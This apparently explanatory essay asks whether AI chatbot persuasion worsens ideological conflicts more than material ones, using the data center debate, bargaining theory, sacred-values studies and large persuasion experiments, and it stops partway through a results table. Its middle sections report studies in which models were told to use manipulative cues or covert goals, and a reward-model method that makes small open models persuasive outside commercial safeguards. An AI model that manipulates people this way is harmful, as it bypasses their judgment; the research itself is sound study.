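# Whether AI Persuasion Intensifies Conflicts over Competing Visions of the Future

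## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, chiefly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe, prefer or do. Researchers mostly study it in single conversations, in which a person talks with a chatbot about an issue and then reports an opinion. The larger political question is whether a bitter dispute gets worse when much of a country is having such conversations. A further question is whether it worsens more when people are fighting over values and the shape of the future than when they are fighting over money, land or jobs. These questions attract interest partly because of an argument that a very productive AI economy would make goods plentiful and leave mainly disputes over values.

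The American argument over data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, contains both kinds of quarrel. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a nationwide halt to building them. Their announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists the safeguards they want before building resumes: AI must not push up electricity prices, its economic gains must reach workers, and companies must not release products that threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".

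The complaint about electricity is about who pays. PJM coordinates the power grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its independent market monitor estimates that data centers have cost the region's 67 million ratepayers about $29 billion over roughly two years, according to NPR's *AI data centers* (2026). Nobody has a clear national figure, partly because nondisclosure agreements hide what particular data centers pay. In Congress, Republicans pushed a bill under which state utilities would consider charging the largest users for the costs they cause, and Senator Chuck Schumer backed a rival bill that he said was stronger. The dispute is hard, but because it is over money, people can settle it by dividing the cost.

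How people could compromise over superintelligence is much less clear. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI vastly more capable than humans. Sanders has sponsored a bill to prohibit it, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. In an open letter, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asks for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety put the number of signatories at over 50,000. On the other side, an industry group told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium on data centers risks rationing access to digital services, and the White House brought technology executives to Washington to commit to paying for the electricity they use. That commitment addresses concerns about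 electricity bills but not the belief that the machines should not exist.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by giving reasons or appeals that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. Simon (2026) makes much the same distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. For example, NPR quotes an estimate that data centers add between $168 and $216 a year to a Maryland customer's electricity bill. A chatbot that wins a Maryland homeowner over to a data center moratorium by showing her this estimate and its source has persuaded her, whereas inventing a figure of $900 would be manipulation.

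Other writers use the words differently, so anyone comparing their results has to keep track of the definitions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as the umbrella term for both rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses the word more broadly still, to cover attention hijacking, relationship-building and outright deception.

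The line is also hard to draw in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client's body. Philosophers have not agreed on a test for such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) groups most of the attempts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each family has trouble with ordinary examples. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, because the target usually knows what is going on, and defining it as any non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) starts from the case of someone who prompts an AI to guilt-trip a person into a charitable donation,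 and likewise concludes that the bypassing test misses some manipulation and wrongly includes some innocent influence.

Selective truth is even less clear-cut. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when told that 90 percent survive it than when told that 10 percent die, though the two statements mean the same thing. A chatbot arguing one side of the data center question chooses between framings like these in nearly every message.

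Persuasion can make a conflict worse without being manipulative. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the harm in how an influence works from the harm in what it leads to, and honest argument can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who is persuaded by good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. Similarly, a chatbot might tell everyone in a county the truth and leave them angrier than before, which a rule that stopped all manipulation would not prevent.

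### Material and ideological conflict

A material conflict is a dispute over who gets resources such as money, land, jobs or energy. For example, households and a data center operator might argue over who pays for a new substation. An ideological conflict is a dispute over which values, beliefs or social order should prevail, as when people disagree over whether to permit superintelligence at all.

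The division is old in sociology. Aubert (1963), in *Competition and dissensus*, distinguished two types of conflict and two corresponding types of resolution. Druckman and Zechmeister (1972), in *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, defined a conflict of interest as a discrepancy between the outcomes two parties prefer when someone has to distribute a scarce resource.

Real disputes are often both at once. *Coping with conflict*, a psychology experiment at Leiden University, acknowledges this and proposes classifying a mixed conflict by whichever issue matters more in it. The experiment shows how little can separate the two kinds. Male students took a position for or against subletting an apartment, then watched what they believed was another participant arguing the opposite. Some had to argue about whether subletting was fair and others about whether it was profitable, but the apartment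 and the choice were the same for everyone.

So the type of a conflict depends partly on how the people in it describe it, and a persuader can change that description. Druckman and Zechmeister propose that a conflict over resources becomes more intense when the parties explicitly derive their positions from opposed values. This is a theoretical proposition, not a measurement. If it is right, a chatbot could intensify the quarrel over electricity bills without changing anyone's view of a fair price, just by repeatedly presenting the bills as part of a battle over the future of humanity.

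### From a conversation to a failed compromise

Public division takes two forms, and either can grow without the other. Ideological polarization is how far apart groups are in their opinions on issues. It is greater in a town where one camp wants no data centers and the other wants no restrictions on them than in a town where the camps disagree about a tax rate. Affective polarization is how much members of opposed groups dislike and distrust one another. It is high between neighbors who would vote for the same electricity tariff but won't speak to each other because they belong to different parties.

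Mobilization means getting people who already agree to act. Giella reports that voters in the November 2026 midterm elections passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development. A campaign for such a measure can try to convince opponents or to get its existing supporters to the polls. A supporter who votes because of a reminder on her phone has acted differently without changing her opinion.

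Escalation is a move to more hostile or damaging means, which range from refusing to compromise to violence. The textbook chapter *Conflict* describes several changes that mark it: soft tactics give way to hard ones, more people take part, and irritation turns into anger. Residents who ask a data center developer for a meeting, then sue, then block the construction road have escalated. Calling this escalation describes their methods without judging whether they are right about the data center.

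For AI persuasion to make a public conflict escalate, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Reach: the AI gets into conversation with people, and they stay in the conversation.
2. Shift: those people change an opinion or an action because of it.
3. Division: the changes leave groups further apart or more hostile to each other.
4. Breakdown: because of that distance or hostility, a compromise fails that would otherwise have succeeded.

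If any link fails, the effect doesn't happen. Simon thinks reach is a serious bottleneck, and says persuading someone is the easy part compared with getting their attention. To use invented numbers, if a chatbot talks with 2 in every 100 voters in a county and changes the vote of one in ten of them, it changes 2 votes in every 1,000. That could decide a very close referendum but wouldn't change the result of most others.

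The later links can fail just as completely. A chatbot could shift many people's views toward the middle, which would reduce division. Or the camps could drift apart and still reach a deal because the officials who negotiate for them need one. But hostility can do damage without being widespread. A dozen people can block a road, and a survey average will probably miss them.

If a link in the chain breaks, AI stops contributing to the conflict, but other causes can still intensify it. NPR describes residents who are furious with local officials over secret agreements with developers, and people can get that angry without a chatbot persuading them.

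### What "especially amplifiable" means

To say that ideological conflicts are especially amplifiable is to say that the same AI persuasion escalates an ideological conflict more than a material one. Someone could reject this claim and still believe that AI persuasion makes every kind of conflict worse.

Write I₀ for the level of escalation in an ideological conflict without AI persuasion and I₁ for the level with it, and M₀ and M₁ for the same levels in a material conflict. The claim is then

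(I₁ − I₀) > (M₁ − M₀).

The claim compares how much AI escalates each conflict, not how heated each was to begin with. Suppose we measure escalation by the share of people who reject any deal, and that share is 40 percent in the ideological dispute over superintelligence and 15 percent in the dispute over electricity bills. After chatbots arrive, the shares rise to 45 and 20 percent. AI has made both conflicts worse, and the ideological one is more bitter throughout, but the claim is false because both shares rose by five points. If the superintelligence share had risen to 48 percent instead, the claim would be true.

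The example also shows that the claim depends on the scale, which is a weakness. Going from 15 to 20 percent is a rise of a third, while going from 40 to 45 is a rise of an eighth, so someone who counts in proportions would call the *material* conflict more amplifiable. No scale is obviously correct, so a researcher has to choose one before seeing the data.

"Same" here means the same model, talking for the same length of time with the same number of people and trying equally hard to persuade them. Campaigns may well buy far more chatbot conversations about the fate of humanity than about substations. Ideological conflicts would then receive more AI persuasion and might escalate more in total, even if they were no more sensitive to a given amount of it. If volume is the problem, limiting it would help whatever the topic, whereas greater sensitivity would be a reason to treat ideological topics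 differently.

### What persuasion experiments can show

In a persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot or join a control group that does not, so that on average the groups differ only in the conversation. Everyone rates their opinion on a numerical scale, and the persuasive effect is the average difference between the groups afterward. In a preregistered experiment, the researchers also put their hypotheses and planned analysis on record before collecting data, which makes it harder to search for a favorable comparison later.

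The meaning of the measured effect depends on what the control group does instead of chatting. In Akbulut and colleagues' design, participants first mark a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then have at least five rounds of conversation with a model that argues for one view, while the control group reads static information cards. Afterward, everyone marks the scale again and decides whether to make a commitment, first in principle and then with money. Because the cards are also one-sided, the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. If both groups began at 50, and the conversation group finished at 62 and the card group at 55, the effect would be 7 points, not 12.

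A change of belief in such a study also doesn't show what kind of influence produced it. Akbulut and colleagues instruct the model to use manipulative cues in one condition. In another, they give it a covert goal but tell it not to deceive anyone. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" in both conditions because a participant may have responded to honest arguments, manipulative cues, or both.

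An experiment of this kind is good evidence about shift, but it doesn't measure reach, because researchers recruit the participants and pay them to sit through the conversation. Linch calls the usual set-ups contrived and gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have in the world, though with moderate uncertainty.

The step from shift to division is the easiest to get wrong, because an average shift in opinion doesn't show whether people have moved apart. Suppose two residents rate their support for a moratorium at 30 and 70. If a chatbot argues for the moratorium with both and moves each up 10 points, to 40 and 80, the persuasive effect is 10 and the gap between them is still 40. If it instead argues each resident's own side and they finish at 20 and 80, their average stays at 50 but the gap grows to 60. A study that reported only the average would show a large effect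 in the first case and would miss the polarization in the second.

A study that measured the gap would also have to compare kinds of conflict to show whether ideological conflicts are especially easy to amplify. Researchers could adapt the subletting experiment to do this. Pairs of people would argue about a single issue, some in terms of fairness and others in terms of money. Half the pairs of each kind would talk with the same chatbot beforehand, and then every pair would try to reach an agreement. If the claim is right, the chatbot should add more failed agreements among the pairs arguing about fairness than among those arguing about money. The test needs all four groups because, without any one of them, researchers could measure the chatbot's effect on only one kind of conflict. The experimenter would still be supplying the chatbot's reach by arranging the conversations.

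## Why disputes over values can be harder to settle than disputes over resources

Both sides lose something in a lawsuit, strike or war, so they would do better to agree at the start on roughly what the fight would have given them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to do this. His model is about war, but the same reasoning applies to other disputes in which fighting harms both sides, and it helps show where values might create obstacles to agreement that money does not.

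### The bargaining range

Two sides, A and B, both want a good whose whole worth is 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b. On average, then, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A will accept any share x that is bigger than p − a. B will accept any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, which means that A's share has to be smaller than p + b. Both sides prefer a settlement to a fight whenever

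p − a < x < p + b.

Suppose A would win a prize worth 1 with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range, 0.2, is the sum of the two losses. A deal that both sides prefer therefore exists whenever fighting causes such losses, however lopsided the odds. In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off.

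Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to what each side stands to gain, so persuasion can change them by changing how much each side values the good. Suppose a campaign convinces both sides that the good is worth twice what they thought, while the damage from fighting stays the same. Each side's relative cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the range of deals both would accept shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.55–0.65. Caring more makes a deal harder to find, but by itself it never rules out every deal.

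Overconfidence can eliminate every deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, B puts A's chance at only 0.4, and each expects to lose 0.1 of the good's value by fighting, A will insist on at least 0.7 of the good and B will concede at most 0.5. Fearon argues that fully rational opponents would disagree like this only if one of them knew something that the other did not, and that opponents often have reasons to hide what they know or to bluff. His other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later have a reason to break it. Both problems can prevent deals over money as well as over values. Fearon's model assumes that the sides can divide the disputed good as finely as they like, so the two kinds of dispute differ in the model only if one involves a good that can't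 be divided that way.

### When nobody can divide the good

The same numbers give a different result if one side must get everything and the other nothing. Whichever side gets nothing prefers to fight, since fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Giving A a share between 0.5 and 0.7 would still satisfy both, but the all-or-nothing condition rules it out.

Even then, a fight doesn't always follow. If the harm to B from fighting were 0.45 instead of 0.1, B's gamble would be worth −0.05, and B would give up the good.

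Fearon mentions abortion and the choice of a king as possible examples of indivisible issues, though he finds neither wholly convincing. He also thinks people can usually get around the problem. With a side payment, A takes the whole good and pays B something worth between 0.3 and 0.5. With a lottery, A gets the good with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and both sides avoid the losses of a fight. The United States used side payments to acquire Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The sides could also take turns. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle the two candidates could have alternated. Fearon supposes that no one thought of this, because alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable domestically.

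He concludes that issues are rarely indivisible by nature and that domestic politics usually makes the remedies unavailable. If he is right, persuasion could do harm beyond making people care more. When leaders can't offer a payment because their voters would find it disgraceful, anyone who changes what voters find disgraceful also changes which deals are possible. That could help a settlement as easily as hinder it.

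*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. The lottery shows why this is plausible. After the draw, the loser has nothing and could still start a fight, which would be worth 0.5 if the loser is A or 0.3 if it is B. The lottery therefore prevents a fight only if something makes the loser accept the result. Within a country, courts and police do much of this enforcement. Elections also help, because parties can take turns in power and losers can try again in a few years.

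Taking turns is less useful when a decision is irreversible. People who believe that superintelligence could end humanity don't expect a later government to be able to undo it. They are also unlikely to accept a lottery, because they object that building superintelligence already gambles with everyone's lives. But negotiators could still compromise on parts of this dispute, such as whether a prohibition lasts two years or twenty and how many kinds of system it covers.

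### What happens when someone offers money for a sacred value

A side payment works only if the other side accepts it, which is unlikely when the dispute is over a sacred value, meaning a value that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict respond when offered such a trade. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

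Each respondent read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version for one group of settlers, Israel gave up 99 percent of the West Bank and there would be two states. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, instead of money, the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which the deal described as sacred to them. This is the right of refugees to go back to their former homes inside Israel.

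Everyone in the study opposed the compromises. The researchers used the term "moral absolutists" for people who rejected any such trade, no matter how great the benefit. They made up 46 percent of the settlers on giving up land, 54 percent of the students on the right of return and Jerusalem, and about four in five of the refugees on the right of return.

As the bargaining model predicts, added material benefits made respondents who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition. The same benefits made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The third version, in which the other side made a symbolic concession, reduced both reactions among absolutists. When Israel made the concession, the odds of reporting intense anger and disgust fell by about half among absolutist students, as did the odds of reporting joy at the news of a suicide attack among absolutist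 refugees. Symbolic Palestinian concessions cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to about a quarter of their previous level.

The symbolic concessions added nothing material, and they didn't seem to make respondents more confident that the deal would work. So there was still something to negotiate, even though offering money had failed. These respondents wanted the other side to give up something sacred of its own. A negotiator who kept raising the payment would have made matters worse without discovering this.

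The evidence is limited because the deals were hypothetical. The researchers also assigned the deals at random but could not assign who was an absolutist, so absolutists may differ from the others in more than how they hold this one value. Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of North American students, had found that people gave up supposedly sacred commitments fairly easily, and some researchers had called such values "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues have the advantage of asking people about a dispute they live with. *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, 2013) lists replications of the backfire effect in disputes over Iran's nuclear energy program, Sharia law in Indonesia, and Kashmir and the Babri Masjid mosque in India.

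Some people hold things sacred that don't seem holy, such as a nuclear energy program or land, the standard example of a material good. Among the settlers, 46 percent considered the land sacred, while the rest did not rule out giving it up in extreme circumstances. The same dispute can therefore be over a material good for one person and a sacred value for another on the same side.

Sheikh and colleagues' study of 1,200 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza offers a little evidence on how easily a persuader can lead people to treat an issue as sacred. The researchers suspected that control over the borders and airspace of a future state was becoming a sacred value. They reminded some people that other Palestinians felt strongly about it, reminded others that Israel rejected it, and asked a control group about the conflict in general. The reminders made no significant difference to how many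 people treated the issue as sacred. But 84 percent of the sample already did, which left little room for an increase, and a one-sentence reminder is a weak form of persuasion.

The same experiment showed that people who held a value sacred were less open to social influence when they ranked its importance. This complicates the idea that value conflicts are especially easy to amplify. AI conversations can change opinions, but the people whose commitments are hardest to bargain over may also be the hardest to persuade. If so, the danger would lie mostly with people who care about an issue but do not yet treat it as non-negotiable.

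### What abundance would change

If material disputes are the ones money can settle, a much richer world should have fewer of them. Eric Drexler makes a careful version of this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He assumes logarithmic utility, meaning doubling a person's resources is worth the same to them whether they start with $100,000 or $100 million.

Suppose two parties start with equal shares and total resources grow by a factor G. A party that keeps half of the new total gains ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. A party that grabs 90 percent ends up with 1.8 times as much, so it gains ln G + ln 1.8. Grabbing therefore adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whatever the growth, while the gain from keeping half rises with G.

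| | Resources grow 1.5-fold | Resources grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from taking 50% | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| Gain from taking 90% | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| Gain from being left with 10% | −1.20 | 5.30 |
| What the grab adds to the 50% gain | 145% | 8.5% |

When growth is modest, taking another party's resources more than doubles the taker's gain and leaves the victim worse off than at the start. Taking them adds about a twelfth to the gain if growth is 1,000-fold, and even the victim ends up 200 times richer than at the start.

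As Drexler partly concedes in a footnote, logarithmic utility gives the grab the same absolute value in both cases, so something else must make the temptation shrink. Drexler appeals to how people see a windfall from their present position, since most people would work harder to double their current wealth than to double an enormous fortune they don't yet have. The risk of conflict is another reason, because an aggressor with rich prospects has much more to lose. If a failed grab starts a fight that leaves the aggressor back where it began, grabbing is a good bet under 1.5-fold growth as long as the chance of failure is below 59 percent. Under 1,000-fold growth, that chance has to be below 8 percent.

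Suppose the parties disagree about one rule that will bind everyone, such as whether anyone may build superintelligence. If resources grow 1,000-fold, each side can have far more land or electricity, but there is still only one rule and one side still loses. People who would give up their preferred rule for enough wealth might still become more cautious, because a fight would put their new wealth at risk. Abundance gives no such reason for caution to people who refuse that trade or who think the wrong rule would make the wealth worthless. It could even make a settlement harder. Drexler observes that some desires are satiable, which helps in disputes over resources, but a person who already has everything money can buy is difficult to compensate for losing a dispute over values.

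Drexler treats competition for resources as only one cause of conflict and does not say that abundance would end it. He calls the desire for power over other people "problematic" for his argument. Status raises a similar difficulty, since even growth that makes everyone rich can't put everyone at the top. His argument also assumes that people will see the expansion in advance and face it as something like a single decision. If the same growth arrives in many small steps, each step looks more like the first column of the table.

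### Whether the future belongs to fanatics' disputes

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues (2026) expect ultimate values, the things people want for their own sake, to matter more as technology improves. Disease and starvation kill a smaller share of people than they did in 1800, and a civilization with very advanced technology could prevent nearly all such deaths. The future would then depend increasingly on what powerful people want. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus suggests that there may be little left to argue about on jobs or affordability, so political disagreements may be much more about ultimate values.

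He also accepts that contests over status could spread as resources become less scarce. That is a large concession, because a fight over rank is not a disagreement about how the world should be. For example, two people who both want to be president may have identical values.

The essay by Althaus and colleagues is mainly about fanaticism, which they define by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Fanaticism is narrower than ideological conflict, and they explicitly distinguish it from strong moral conviction, citing Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, sought allies and rejected violence. Evidence about fanatics therefore doesn't necessarily apply to everyone who opposes a data center on principle.

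Drawing partly on Fearon, they go through five causes of war and argue that fanaticism worsens four of them:

- Overconfidence: ISIS set out to build a caliphate with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, against a coalition whose American member alone spent hundreds of billions on its military.
- Indivisibility: people with sacred values treat even a small compromise as betrayal.
- Unchecked leaders: fanatics in power nearly always set up autocracies, whose rulers can start wars without bearing the costs.
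- Commitment problems: people believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises. Nazi Germany had a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union and invaded it anyway.

They find little reason to think that fanaticism worsens the remaining cause, private information and bluffing.

They add that whole populations can come to want war, as when volunteers from more than eighty countries joined ISIS. This undermines a basic assumption of the bargaining model, because Fearon's result requires fighting to be a net loss for the two sides combined. In the first example, if A regards the fight as an honor worth a net 0.15, while B still loses 0.1, A will demand at least 0.75 and B will concede at most 0.7. No deal is possible, even though the good is perfectly divisible.

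Their account of indivisibility is too strong, however. They write that no concession is acceptable to someone who treats a thing as infinitely valuable, and cite experiments by Ginges and colleagues to show that bargaining can backfire. But the same experiments found that symbolic concessions made people with sacred values less hostile, so at least some of them respond to some offers.

Althaus and colleagues seek historical support by classifying deaths from mass violence since 1800. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities and that fanatical actors were responsible for 69 percent of the deaths, but they admit to making many debatable judgment calls. One reader objected that the method was circular because it counted only intentional killing and then found fanatics behind it. Althaus replies that people also kill intentionally for profit or strategy,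 and that two of the ten cases, Leopold's Congo and the First World War, were not mainly fanatical. This answers the objection, though the figures still depend on who counts as a fanatic.

A more damaging objection is that ideology often accompanies a conflict without causing it. One commenter compares it to a little rider on an elephant that would have trampled just as many people without him. The commenter says the Mongols did not think their enemies were evil and just wanted an empire, and that an imbalance of power made both their conquests and Western colonialism possible. A reply in the thread argues that great imbalances can be peaceful, as with American dominance from about 1990 to 2015, and that the Holocaust and the Great Purge plausibly would not have happened without fanaticism. The commenter had already conceded that the purge was an exception, since it was useless to the people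 who ordered it. It is harder to tell whether ideology causes wars of conquest, because the conqueror gains land whatever he believes.

On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, another commenter argued that confident, seemingly rational worldviews can be dangerous too. The commenter cited Indonesia, where killers murdered between 500,000 and 1 million people in 1965–66 with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. Althaus replied that fanatical anti-communism largely drove the killings and that they violated liberal principles. That may be true, but this kind of answer is risky because the label "fanatical" can't help predict which believers will support a massacre if it is applied only to those who end up supporting one.

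### What civil wars show

Civil wars allow a less selective test, since researchers can compare ideological rebels with others across many countries. Basedau, Deitch and Zellman (2022), in *Rebels with a Cause*, coded the ideological claims of rebels and governments in armed conflicts within states from 1946 to 2017. They found that ideology made conflicts longer, but they found little evidence that it made the fighting more intense. Rebel criminality best explained intensity. Secular ideologies tended to prolong conflicts during the Cold War, and religious ones have become more important since.

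In *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2025) compared 41 civil wars in which the main rebel group was Marxist with 137 in which it was not. At any given point, the Marxist wars ended at a rate 33 to 44 percent lower, depending on the controls. The 33 percent estimate, which also controlled for region, was only weakly significant. The Marxist wars also had more battle deaths on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for duration and a full set of other factors. This fits what Basedau and colleagues found. Ideological wars may kill more people mainly because they last longer.

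Balcells and Kalyvas argue that ideology prolonged Marxist rebels' wars by making the rebels good at surviving. These rebels built disciplined organizations, with political officers alongside military ones, and put great effort into governing and recruiting civilians. That suited them to guerrilla warfare, which is slow, and they fought 83 percent of their wars that way, compared with 45 percent for other rebels. If Balcells and Kalyvas are right, these wars could have lasted a long time even without an indivisible dispute or a refusal to compromise.

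An earlier result counts even more strongly against the idea that ideologues can't make deals. *Did Marxism Make a Difference?* (Kalyvas and Balcells, 2010) found that wars with Marxist insurgents were more likely to end in a negotiated compromise than other civil wars. It suggests that highly disciplined rebels were readier to compromise, or perhaps better at sticking to a deal. The second explanation is consistent with commitment problems, since a government has more reason to sign an agreement with leaders whose fighters will obey it. However, the 2025 article, which sorted outcomes into rebel victories, draws and government victories, found that the type of rebel did not significantly predict how a war ended. A draw is not the same as a negotiated settlement, so this later result neither refutes nor supports the earlier one.

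None of these datasets includes ideological disputes that people settled before any fighting, so they can't show whether ideological disputes are more likely than others to turn violent. They also don't show whether propaganda affects ideological wars more than wars over oil.

The categories also overlap. Twelve of the 41 Marxist wars were fights for secession too, so they were partly about control of territory. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front, a Marxist group that fought for independence from Ethiopia, held mass political education classes, but it also redistributed land and controlled rents and prices. Researchers code its war as ideological, though some of the people affected, such as landlords in its towns, may have cared mostly about rents.

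## How far AI conversations move opinions and actions

AI persuasion can worsen a conflict only if it changes what people think or do. Researchers have tested this step more thoroughly than the others between persuasion and conflict, and the findings have changed quickly. A meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AI about as persuasive as people on average, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Newer models were more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of similar effects outside experiments.

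### The size of the effect

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports three experiments in which British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the position, which came from a list of 707 that they had balanced between left and right. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but many people took part more than once, and the number of different people was 42,357.

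On average, the conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the average was 15.2 points. Someone who began at 30 would typically have ended at about 45, still slightly opposed. Participants could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

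Part of the effect came from the back-and-forth. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people about 9 points. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. Beyond policy questions, chatbots have also changed voters' minds in experiments around national elections.

Most of the change wears off. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a 9-point shift had shrunk to 3 or 4 points. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with expert human persuaders and surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lasting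 shift of 2 points would leave most people on the side they started on. Neither follow-up tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In the levers study, bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasion. But among the models that AI companies had finished and released themselves, size predicted very little about how persuasive a model was. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, though outsiders think both are considerably larger.

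The March 2025 version of the model was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. They differed in their post-training, the further training that shapes how an already built language model behaves. The researchers' best estimate is that multiplying a model's training computing by 100 would add 3.2 points, so an ordinary product update apparently added more than that.

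Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training models to persuade. Training open models, whose inner workings anyone can modify, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference. They had more success with a separate "reward model" trained to predict how far each possible reply would change the listener's mind. They generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the open models' average of 7.3. The companies' own models gained only 0.6 points on an average of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

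With this help, a small open model that could run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers infer that people with limited resources could build a highly persuasive system and avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models. That is a real concern, but their reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with research participants, and someone starting from nothing would find that data expensive to collect.

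The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers gave the models one of eight prompts, and the most successful, which told them to focus on facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out the person's own views before arguing were both less effective than the plain instruction. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point.

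Moral appeals made by AI have had weak effects, which counts against the expectation that AI will inflame disputes over values by moralizing. The appeals may be weak because a machine makes them, since the same appeal could work better from a person whom listeners believe capable of caring.

The researchers think the common factor is information density, the number of checkable factual claims the model makes. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Across the prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so on this evidence alone the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect.

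### Against debaters and canvassers

If making more claims is more persuasive, AI has an advantage because it can write faster than any person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing AI with human experts in four preregistered experiments, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people targeted for persuasion didn't know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten British policy positions, and the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

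The researchers sought out strong human opponents for the AI. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them. A British fundraising firm supplied 19 professional canvassers, who had typically already held about 10,000 conversations. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000.

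| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, while the others come from an analysis that pools the first three.

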